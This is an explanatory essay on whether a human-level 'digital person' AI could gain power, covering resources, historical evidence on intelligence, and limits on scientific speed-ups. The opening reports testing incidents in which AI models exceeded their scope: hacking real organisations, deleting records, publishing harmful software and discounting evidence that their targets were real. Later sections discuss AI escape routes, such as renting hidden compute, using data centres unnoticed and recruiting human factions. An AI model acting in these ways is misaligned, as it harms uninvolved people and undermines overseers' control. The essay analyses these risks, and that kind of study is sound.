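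Anthropic has published the most detail about harm. It examined four incidents in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the first three organisations affected had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

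Anthropic at first blamed operational failures and thought the models had sincerely believed the real internet was part of the simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued the task despite the possible harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, hid what they did or worked with other agents. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model's conduct hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

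The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

These incidents are weak evidence of how AI systems normally behave, because the testers had asked the models to break into something and had switched off the safeguards that come with released versions. When Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, it found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew of.

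Anthropic's incidents are much better evidence of what internet access can do without resources. The models had no budget and no human accomplices, but they got into several organisations with just an internet connection. Models from the same year had great difficulty selling even a funeral programme. At one point, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a service it needed, found none and used a free alternative.

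This contrast may arise because anyone who meets a computer's technical conditions can get in, whereas a customer has to decide to trust the seller. Nintil makes the related argument that great intelligence should help more with code, which follows strict rules, than with societies, which are hard to predict. The models that broke in obtained data and temporary access, but none of them turned these into money or computers that they could keep.

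### Does "unlimited resources" assume the conclusion?

Unlimited resources would make almost anyone powerful, so a critic can object that the thought experiment gives the digital person power at the start and then attributes that power to their intelligence.

One way to test the complaint is to compare what the digital person and an ordinary person could achieve with the same budget. Suppose a research foundation with $10 billion a year would develop two new drugs in a decade under an average director and five under the digital person. The digital person's ability would then account for three of the five drugs. This difference could shrink as the budget grows, because the average director could hire the best scientists and follow their advice.

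The complaint is right about literally unlimited resources, but that doesn't mean ability stops mattering once a budget is large. The US government spends around $7 trillion a year and has not cured Alzheimer's disease. Without software like the digital person, even a director with that much money couldn't hire a thousand copies of the best scientist on the staff, each able to work day and night.

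Proponents can also drop the assumption and explain where the resources would come from. Karnofsky gives two answers, that AI systems could earn them and that people would supply them in the hope of profit. The first involves a loop, in which copies earn money, rent more hardware and use it to run more copies. If each copy earns *w* dollars a year, costs *c* dollars a year to run and spends all its income on running copies, the number of copies is multiplied every year by

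*w* ÷ *c*.

If each copy could earn $100,000 on hardware costing $10,000, like Hanson's lawyer, the number of copies would grow tenfold each year. At that rate, one copy would become a million in six years without any gift of money. But wages would fall long before then, as in Hanson's forecast, and growth would stop when *w* fell to *c*.

The loop also can't start unless *w* is greater than *c*. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents cost about $2,800 to run and earned nothing, so for them *w* ÷ *c* was zero. The digital person would surely do better, since an outstanding programmer working remotely can earn far more than $10,000 a year. But that income depends on an employer who is willing to hire software or doesn't know that the programmer is software.

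Karnofsky's second answer has more support at present. He expects the company that builds the first such AI to run hundreds of millions of copies because it would be profitable, and other businesses to involve AI systems in major decisions and perhaps let them control vehicles and robots. People already give AI agents resources on a smaller scale. In every business test above, somebody gave an agent money before it had earned any, and OpenAI supplied the computing power for the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. An AI system can therefore get resources without being good at making money, if its owners expect a return.

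### Receiving resources and having to acquire them

An owner can restrict or withdraw the resources it provides. Anthropic kept control of Claudius's purchases, and any owner can cancel a card or switch off a server. An AI system can use everything its owner provides while it does what the owner wants. If it works against the owner, it has to hide this or break away and rely on what it can earn or steal.

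For this reason, the hopeful version of the thought experiment requires the digital person to control fewer resources than some of the frightening ones do. If the digital person is curing diseases for a company that wants them cured, the company can pay for the work. The same is true of a dictator who wants a weapon. But a digital person trying to seize power from everyone, including its owners, must at some point hold resources that nobody else can take back.

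Thinking faster wouldn't eliminate the delays in acquiring resources. If a bank takes three days to open an account, a digital person who thinks 100 times faster than a human would experience the wait as 300 days. Suppliers, landlords and employees might also refuse or become suspicious. A digital person with an established laboratory could begin work at once, while one without a laboratory would first need an income and probably a human to sign the lease.

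The digital person would also need computers to run on. Nintil argues that models as large as an AGI could run well only in big data centres, so good security at a handful of companies would make escape much harder. Shulman, who reviewed the essay, thought that running such a model across scattered machines was more practical than Nintil suggests, and that an intruder might use part of a data centre without its owners noticing. The essay also cites a simulation in which spreading the training of a large model across distant sites made it 1.3 to 3.5 times slower. That slowdown would be expensive but would not rule the method out.

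An AI that wanted more computing power might find it easier to rent computers than to hack into them. Karnofsky considers a world that has deliberately limited human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers. He borrows Shulman's phrase for this, "dry tinder everywhere", because an AI that escaped with a little money would find plenty of hardware to rent and few other AIs competing for it. To outsiders, it might look like a few people renting servers for financial trading. Cloud companies could make this harder by verifying their customers' identities, though asking for a date of birth would not be enough.

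## Does exceptional intelligence make a person powerful?

The thought experiment depends on its opening premise that a person of the highest ability is already formidable, even with ordinary means. If that is true, a more brilliant mind would probably have done much better than the AI agents that had money and an internet connection but failed to find customers. We can check the premise against history, because we know what became of many very clever people.

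### Politicians and chief executives in Sweden

Sweden has unusually good evidence, because its armed forces used to test nearly every man at about 18, before he had a career. A written test measured abilities such as reasoning and verbal comprehension on a scale from 1 to 9. Psychologists also interviewed recruits to rate qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Decades later, researchers could look up what work the same men were doing.

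Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, collected records on more than 200,000 people who stood for national or local office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, of whom about 50,000 won. They had test scores for the male candidates born between 1951 and 1980. On the written test, mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the male population, and members of parliament about 0.84. A standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, is 15 points on the usual IQ scale, so these averages correspond to IQs of about 110 and 113. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one Swedish man in five scores at least as high as the average member of parliament.

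Family background explains only part of the gap between elected politicians and the population. Elected politicians also outscored their siblings, by a margin 70% as large. The fathers of elected councillors had incomes spread almost evenly across the national range.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same military tests to study chief executives. The sample was 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the written test and higher than 92% in the interview. Almost a third of these executives had scored six or lower on the written test, where five is average.

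Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. The interview rating had a weight of 58%, the written test 31% and height 12%. By this estimate, an extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Founders, whose position is closest to that of a digital person starting with nothing, scored slightly lower than the chief executives of companies outside family control.

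The same figures imply that about 145 of the 1.3 million men in the sample were chief executives of large companies. About 25 of these executives (17%) had the top written score, which the army gave to the best 4% of recruits, or about 52,000 men. A man with the top score was therefore roughly four times as likely as the average man to run a large company, but his chance was still only about 1 in 2,000.

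This is partly because there are so few of these jobs. If all 145 had gone to men with the top score, each man's chance would have been about 1 in 360. But scarcity doesn't explain who got them. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men in lower management had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. Connections, ambition and luck presumably had a large influence on who was chosen.

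Many of the cleverest people had also gone into other work. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with people in several professions and found that doctors had the highest written scores. Academic economists and political scientists came next but had some of the lowest leadership ratings. This makes it hard to separate what intelligence makes possible from what intelligent people choose to do, since some of the doctors might have made formidable politicians if they had wanted to.

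### Gifted children forty years later

The American study *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed 1,037 males and 613 females whom researchers had identified in the 1970s as being in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organisations.

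These rates are far higher than one would expect from 1,650 ordinary children. Lubinski and colleagues also counted 7,572 refereed articles, or 4.6 per person, and 681 patents, about four for every ten people. Still, at least 91% of the group held none of the three kinds of position. Many may have had excellent careers elsewhere, for example as surgeons or engineers, but people in the top 1% usually ended up with a good professional life rather than great power.

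The study doesn't isolate the effect of ability, because gifted children often have educated parents, and talent searches exist partly to help the children they find. Comparing siblings, as the Swedish study did, would remove some of these influences. Both kinds of study are also limited at the very top of the range. The Swedish test gave the same score to everyone in the top 4%, so it could not distinguish a bright engineer from the best mathematician of the century. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose steadily with their traits, with no sign that the benefit stopped at high scores. But the traits explained only about a tenth of the pay gap between large-company chief executives and other men.

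The evidence supports a weak version of the opening premise. Intelligence helps people reach powerful positions, and the people who reach them are usually well above average in intelligence. But a high score isn't enough, and most people who have one don't have much power. An argument that the digital person would be formidable must therefore rely on extreme ability, which these studies hardly measure, or on the advantages of being software, which they don't measure.

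### Chollet's case that ability depends on civilisation

The best-known sceptical argument came from François Chollet, creator of the neural network library Keras. In a 2017 essay, he argued that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, is implausible. Yudkowsky quoted and answered much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

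Chollet argues that "intelligence is not a superpower". If the brain alone determined what people could do, he says, those with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and would take over the world. He thinks they don't because most human ability is outside the brain, in language, books, computers and other people. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learnt a few thousand words and never seen writing. Chollet thinks an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today.

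Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees that intelligence alone has seldom made anyone influential. His example is William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs. But Barak disagrees with Chollet about the effect of having more minds. He thinks a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than ours.

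Chollet's argument is convincing about a mind cut off from civilisation, but the digital person has internet access and can use much of the same recorded knowledge as everyone else. Being software would also make that knowledge easier to absorb. Chollet points out that as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. Yudkowsky replies that this happens because every new human has to start from nothing. Copies of the digital person would start with what the original had already learned, like Hanson's trained uploads. By Chollet's own argument, the copies could also become powerful if there were enough of them to build up their own tools and knowledge.

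Chollet also claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky answers by imagining AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can experiment only on computers. He guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast, because experiments would hold the researchers back. By Amdahl's law, the rule for partial speed-ups from the discussion of copies, this would require that thinking now takes up about 98% of research time. That seems high for a field in which people spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to adapt by running smaller experiments, which would help, but he gives no evidence for the figure of 50.

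The two agree more on this point than their essays suggest. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that people can accelerate any problem-solving process. He denies that this leads to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. A fiftyfold gain from a thousandfold speed-up is consistent with such bottlenecks, but it would still be an enormous change.

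The disagreement about intelligence explosions has continued. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic think automating AI research could trigger one. The digital person doesn't need an explosion, because the thought experiment assumes their ability from the start. They could therefore be powerful even if Chollet is right about explosions.

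### Intelligence and power as separate things

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that we should worry about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Knowledge and tools let people today alter the planet's climate, which people before technology could not do, although their bodies and brains were almost the same.

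On this view, an AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor think the AI would not be more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. They accept that machines have far surpassed humans at chess, where fast calculation decides the game, but they expect few other tasks to resemble chess in this way. They argue that in many areas trained people already perform nearly as well as anyone could, because the remaining errors come from chance.

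Narayanan and Kapoor give elections as one example. If all the available evidence gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, the best anyone can do is predict a win and be wrong four times in ten, so a genius would do no better than a competent pollster. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They consider existing tests of persuasion too easy. In one, subjects only had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

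Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as a mind could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 follow-up, that he mistook their claim for one about biology. They count polls, training and software, all of which improve, as part of a forecaster's ability. They think a well-trained team with fairly simple tools can already learn almost everything there is to learn from the evidence.

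That is a claim about low returns to intelligence, meaning that more or better thinking would add little if everything else stayed the same. It is plausible for forecasting a single election, but less so for work such as looking for a flaw in a computer program, where the answer exists and a longer search is more likely to find it. Whether the digital person could gain power would therefore depend partly on whether doing so is more like forecasting or finding flaws.

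In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four chess experts. Yudkowsky infers that people combine their brainpower very inefficiently, so a superior mind need not match the total brainpower of everyone opposing it. But chess gives both sides the same pieces, while a digital person opposing a government would start in a much weaker position, with no army, courts or police.

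Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction also affects which safeguards they favor. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing and focus on preventing capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, for example by giving a system access only to what it needs for its task. In the thought experiment, this would mean letting the digital person be brilliant but denying them unlimited resources and unrestricted internet access. The follow-up essay argues that many limits on an AI's power are outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

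The weakness in this position is that earlier tools, such as tractors, had no goals of their own and so no use for the power they gave people. An AI that can pursue goals might try to weaken the external limits on it, and people relying on AI tools to stop it would need to trust those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring and automatic shut-offs for this reason, but it is unclear how well these would work against a very capable AI.

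By 2026, "normal technology" had become the name of one side in a wider debate. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as placing AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) disagrees in his newsletter, *Import AI 458*, arguing that AI cannot be a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past inventions. This objection seems logically right, but Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that gradual effects would give institutions time to respond, whatever we call the technology.

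### Humans and chimpanzees

The most common reply to this scepticism is that intelligence has given humans power over other species. Yudkowsky objects that Chollet's reasoning would also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. No chimpanzee has ever built a rocket, yet humans have reached the Moon, so he argues that the limits of the cleverest humans don't show what a better mind could do.

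The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a good answer to anyone who claims that intelligence never brings power. It gives less support to the claim that the digital person would be powerful, because the thought experiment assumes that this person has a human mind. Humans and chimpanzees have different kinds of mind, so the comparison is better evidence about what Vinge called strong superhumanity.

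Humans also took a very long time to gain their advantage. People with brains like ours lived for most of their history without writing or metal. Yudkowsky's own example shows how much accumulated knowledge matters. He imagines giving someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. That person's brain would be as good as ours, but they wouldn't recognise the design as a way to cool a house, because nobody had yet discovered how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related.

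Copying and speed could shorten such a delay. At a speed-up of 100, a copy could do five centuries of thinking in five years, and many copies could divide the subjects among themselves. They could not get all of the knowledge by thinking, because some discoveries, such as how gases behave, require measurements in the physical world. Even so, a population of fast copies resembles the early human species more closely than any single genius does, so the comparison with chimpanzees becomes relevant again.

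### The conquistadors

A second historical reply is that small groups have overthrown large states. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that groups such as the Spanish conquistadors have repeatedly turned fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning into dominance. They add that the conquerors' brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

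Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in the middle of his own army.

But Cortés needed far more than 500 soldiers to win. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. He recovered because the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, sheltered his army and joined it. By the final siege he had Spanish reinforcements and tens of thousands of local allies, who did most of the fighting. A smallpox epidemic, which Cortés had not planned and did not understand, had meanwhile killed much of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac.

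Pizarro also arrived at a lucky moment. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother in a civil war that followed their father's death, possibly from a disease that Europeans had brought to the Americas. Even with several peoples under Inca rule on their side, the Spanish took until 1572 to defeat the last Inca stronghold.

Other expeditions with the same steel, horses and guns failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. Anyone who looks only at Cortés and Pizarro will therefore overestimate what a small, well-equipped group could expect to achieve.

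The Spanish had better weapons and knew more about distant places, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power comes from tools. Even if the conquests don't show that intelligence brings power, they do show how few outsiders it can take to bring down a state with many enemies. Through his interpreter, Malintzin, Cortés could find out who hated the Aztecs and make agreements with them. A digital person could do something similar by email, in every language, with hundreds of factions at once, even if they shared only an enemy with it and felt no loyalty to it.

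The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting and could not know what Spanish rule would bring. Modern governments know this history and would probably be more suspicious of a new ally that nobody could meet. They can also share information with each other more easily. But a government might still decide, because of rivalry with its neighbours, that the digital person was less dangerous than they were.

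### What John von Neumann did and did not control

John von Neumann, the mathematician in Yudkowsky's examples, was unusually close to power, so his career is a better test than a brilliant recluse's would be.

Von Neumann was born in Budapest in 1903, did important work in pure mathematics and quantum theory in his twenties, and moved to Princeton in 1930. During the Second World War he advised the Los Alamos laboratory, where he helped work out how explosives could squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly enough to set off a nuclear explosion. In 1945 he wrote a report describing a computer that keeps its program in the same memory as its data, as most computers still do. He later chaired a committee that urged the US Air Force to build long-range nuclear missiles quickly, and President Eisenhower gave the project top priority in 1955. That year, von Neumann joined the five-member Atomic Energy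 Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme.

Few scientists have influenced the world so much, which supports the opening premise. But most of his influence depended on other people wanting what he could provide. The government already wanted a bomb, and he helped to make one work. The missile committee's advice mattered because the Air Force had asked for it and Eisenhower acted on it. His ideas about computers spread because he let others use them. Those ideas drew on work by the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who resented how much credit he received.

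Von Neumann did not get his way when powerful people disagreed with him. In the spring of 1945, he sat on the committee that recommended targets for the atomic bomb, and he favoured Kyoto. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had visited the city and removed it from the list. Around 1950, von Neumann argued for a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, because he thought war was almost certain and would be worse later. The United States did not attack, and the war he expected did not happen.

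That mistake supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of forecasting. Von Neumann had helped found game theory, the mathematical study of conflict, and had access to secret information, but he was wrong about the most important strategic question of his time. He also suggested in 1955 that energy might be free within a few decades.

Even in mathematics, von Neumann did not always come first. In 1930 he heard the logician Kurt Gödel announce that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Within weeks, von Neumann deduced from this that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, and he wrote to Gödel, who had already found the same result. Faster thinking would probably have helped von Neumann get there first, since the two were only weeks apart.

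Von Neumann never ran for office, commanded troops or built a company. His career therefore shows how much influence he gained as an adviser, and he might have gained more if he had tried to seize power. His career also ended early, as he was diagnosed with cancer in 1955 and died in February 1957, aged 53.

A digital von Neumann would not have died of cancer, and copying would have let him do more work at once. The real von Neumann divided his time between Los Alamos, the armed forces, private companies and his own research. With a hundred copies, he could have worked full-time for all of them and sat on every technical committee in Washington. This would not have saved his plan for Kyoto, because Stimson didn't want to destroy the city and didn't need expert advice to decide that. But Eisenhower had to rely on specialists about missiles, and most of the specialists available to him might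 have been copies of von Neumann.

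## What good could the digital person do, and what would slow it down?

A digital person who offered people something they already wanted, such as cures for diseases, would find willing backers, as von Neumann did. It is uncertain how much sooner the cures would arrive.

### Karnofsky's digital people

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky takes the idea of a copied person literally. He imagines the copy living in a virtual environment and reacting to virtual hunger, weather and email just as the original would. He assumes that digital people are conscious, have human rights and can do most human jobs. He agrees that they need not age or die, which is what stories about uploading tend to focus on, but he thinks other consequences matter far more.

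One of these is economic growth. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the past century, and Karnofsky thinks copying people could make it double every year or even every month until it reached some limit. An economy that doubles every 25 years grows by about a third in a decade, while one that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold. Karnofsky accepts that people without bodies might be poor substitutes in jobs that need physical skill or face-to-face contact, but he thinks they could do everything needed to produce more computers, and so more digital people. Mines, factories and power stations would have to grow at the same pace, so the forecast depends heavily on how quickly people and robots can build things.

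Karnofsky also borrows a gentler alternative to Shulman's disposable copies from Hanson's book The Age of Em. A temporary copy could finish its task and retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to save money. If running costs are proportional to speed, a copy that retires at a thousandth of its working speed would cost as much over a thousand years as it did in one year of work. It would experience only one year of retirement in that time, but people who would never agree to deletion might agree to this.

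Digital people could also learn about themselves by experiment. Suppose researchers want to know whether meditation makes people happier. They can assign volunteers to meditate or not at random, but people differ so much that they need a lot of volunteers. By a common rule of thumb, a study with a good chance of detecting an effect needs about

16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

people in each group, where σ measures how widely happiness varies between people and δ is the size of the effect. If the variation is five times the effect, that means 400 meditators and 400 others. A digital person could instead make copies, have some of them meditate for several years at high speed, and compare them with the rest. The copies would start out identical, so most of the variation would disappear. If what remained was only as large as the effect, 16 copies in each group would be enough.

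The result would apply only to that one person, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other people to find out whether meditation helps in general. Karnofsky also warns that such experiments could lead to enormous abuse without strict rules on consent. He thinks that with those rules, digital people could test their own prejudices by having copies hear the same argument from speakers who appear to differ in race or gender.

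The meditation experiment needs a copied human. An AGI built by machine learning could run many experiments on itself, but psychologists would learn little about people from them.

Many of the other benefits Karnofsky describes would go to the digital people themselves. Their environment could be free of hunger, disease and violence, but that wouldn't help a biological person with cancer unless the digital people worked on a cure. Whoever controlled the server could also make that environment a prison, or program it to return to an earlier state whenever someone was about to remove its ruler from power. Karnofsky thinks a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that early decisions might determine which.

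### Why Amodei expects a century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei focuses on biological humans. He predicts that his country of geniuses would allow biology and medicine to make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. His guesses for that period include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that it might be too soon to confirm the longer lifespan by then. He doubts that even powerful AI would make mind uploading possible in the same period, so on his forecast most diseases could be gone before the first of Karnofsky's digital people existed.

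Amodei also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by about 87% in a century (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13), and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. His figure therefore requires somewhat more progress than a compressed century of the existing trend would bring.

Many biologists doubt that AI can do so much, because they think it can analyse their data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that they should imagine AI as a biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. Powerful AI would choose experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new ways to measure things. The digital person fits this description, since a brilliant biologist without hands could still direct a laboratory, much as senior scientists direct their graduate students.

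His main argument is that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most of them are techniques for measuring or altering living things. They include advanced microscopes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method of editing genes that scientists adapted from bacteria. Amodei thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and gives several reasons:

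- The same few researchers often make more than one of them, which suggests skill rather than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Successful projects often began as cheap side projects, so ingenuity seems to matter more than large budgets.
- Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so different teams could work on them at the same time.

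The evidence is weaker than it first appears. A scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets more money, better equipment and first choice of students, all of which help with the next one. Cheap projects that failed are also much harder to find than those that succeeded.

The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. Biologists noticed the unusual repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but they found the clue to their purpose only in the 2000s, when databases contained enough viral genomes to show that bacteria were storing fragments of them. A genius reading the literature in 1990 would not have had enough genomes to see this. In 2007 an experiment confirmed that the sequences were part of an immune system, and five years later biologists showed how to aim it at a chosen piece of DNA. More talent might well have shortened those five years.

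Even so, a large number of excellent biologists who had read everything would probably find useful connections that others had missed. Amodei presents his tenfold increase as a guess.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei treats the returns to intelligence the way economists treat the benefit of an extra worker or machine. He gives the example of an air force, which gains nothing from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He rejects both the idea that a very intelligent AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that could be in short supply when intelligence is plentiful.

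The speed of the outside world would limit how fast the digital person could make progress. Cells take time to divide, patients take time to get better or worse, and it takes time to build equipment and talk to people. Scientists often can't choose an experiment until they have seen the result of the previous one, so a series of experiments takes a minimum amount of time however clever the experimenter is.

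**Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do much better with the same results, though it might get a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, the data is often poor. When Amodei measured the proteins in biological samples, he could not tell which type of cell a protein had come from. Some writers think the need for data also limits how capable an AI can become, because people learn most jobs by practising them and AI companies have no records of most of that practice.

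**Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only ten days, since 2^10 is about 1,000. Greater intelligence might produce better instruments, but each further thousandfold improvement in accuracy would add only another ten days.

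Human constraints such as laws, habits and governments slow many projects, though some of them protect people. Amodei expects an aligned AI to respect these constraints even when they are inefficient. He says regulation or misplaced fears greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies worked. High costs also held both back, so a genius who removed every unnecessary rule might still have found few customers.

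**Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. The speed limit would delay even ordinary conversations between very fast copies. A round trip between London and New York through optical fibre takes a message about 55 milliseconds. Two copies in those cities running 10,000 times faster than humans would experience a wait of more than nine minutes for each reply.

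Amodei thinks intelligence could find ways around most of these obstacles over time, but not around physical laws. For example, better cell cultures might replace some animal experiments, and better evidence might persuade a government to simplify its drug trials.

### How waiting reduces the benefit of speed

A short formula shows how much a fast mind gains when part of its work consists of waiting. Suppose a fraction *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for the world and the rest on thinking. If the thinking runs *s* times faster, the whole project runs

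1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting in place of the computation that has to happen in order.

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that developing a drug can take up to 15 years. Take a made-up split in which 12 of those years are spent growing cells, treating patients and waiting for decisions, so *w*, the share of time spent waiting, is 0.8. At a speed-up of 100, the other three years, spent thinking, would shrink to 11 days, but the 12 years of waiting would remain. The project would run 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.002), or about 1.25, times faster.

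Suppose a software project takes 100 weeks, only one of which is spent waiting, so *w* is 0.01. At the same speed-up, the project would take just under two weeks, which is about 50 times faster. The programmers would therefore find the digital person far more helpful than the drug company would.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
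|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 99 times |

Amodei's forecast for biology requires roughly a tenfold acceleration. Thinking 100 times faster could achieve this on its own only if waiting took up no more than about 9% of research time. That is hard to believe, because biology depends on growing cells and treating patients. If waiting takes up 80%, the geniuses would also have to make it about eight times shorter, either by needing fewer experiments or by finding quicker ones.

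They could also run more projects at once. Ten times as many laboratories working on independent problems should make roughly ten times as many discoveries, even if each project takes as long as before. Amodei relies on this when he suggests that a thousand years of progress might be possible in 5 to 10 years, though he doubts that anyone could fit a hundred years of progress into one year. More laboratories would not speed up a series of discoveries in which each depends on the last.

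A century of biology probably contains many such sequences. Regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR in late 2023, 11 years after biologists showed how to aim it at chosen DNA. Three steps of that length in a row would take 33 years. Amodei allows about a year to develop a very effective drug from start to finish. So his forecast depends on shortening each step from around a decade to a year or two.

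He thinks this is possible because better drugs would speed up many trials. Most new drugs work only slightly, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether they work at all. By the rule of thumb from the meditation study, a drug with five times the effect needs a twenty-fifth as many patients. Amodei's best example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two.

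The vaccines also show how little of the development time can go to thinking. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and spent nearly all the months until December making and testing it. A faster designer would have saved two days at most. The testing went quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus that researchers could soon compare vaccinated volunteers with unvaccinated ones. A drug for a rare or slow disease would not have this advantage, however well it worked.

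### Protein design and a drug for scarred lungs

Two cases from 2026 show where AI has saved time in biology and where delays remain. In November, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could design proteins, which usually requires specialised biology models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the models do this with reasoning and ordinary computer code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets in the body. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and helped choose which designs to test.

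The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because results depend heavily on the targets. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

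The models did much better when they started from antibodies that already worked. They designed 182 new versions of the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 70% of these attached. They also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 66% of the 272 new versions still attached.

A laboratory can test many designs at once, and at a success rate of 10.9%, a batch of 26 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one that works. A designer who was right every time would need to test only one protein, which would save materials but little time, since making and testing one takes about as long as making and testing the batch. A better designer would save more time on problems that need several rounds of testing, because good early guesses can make later rounds unnecessary.

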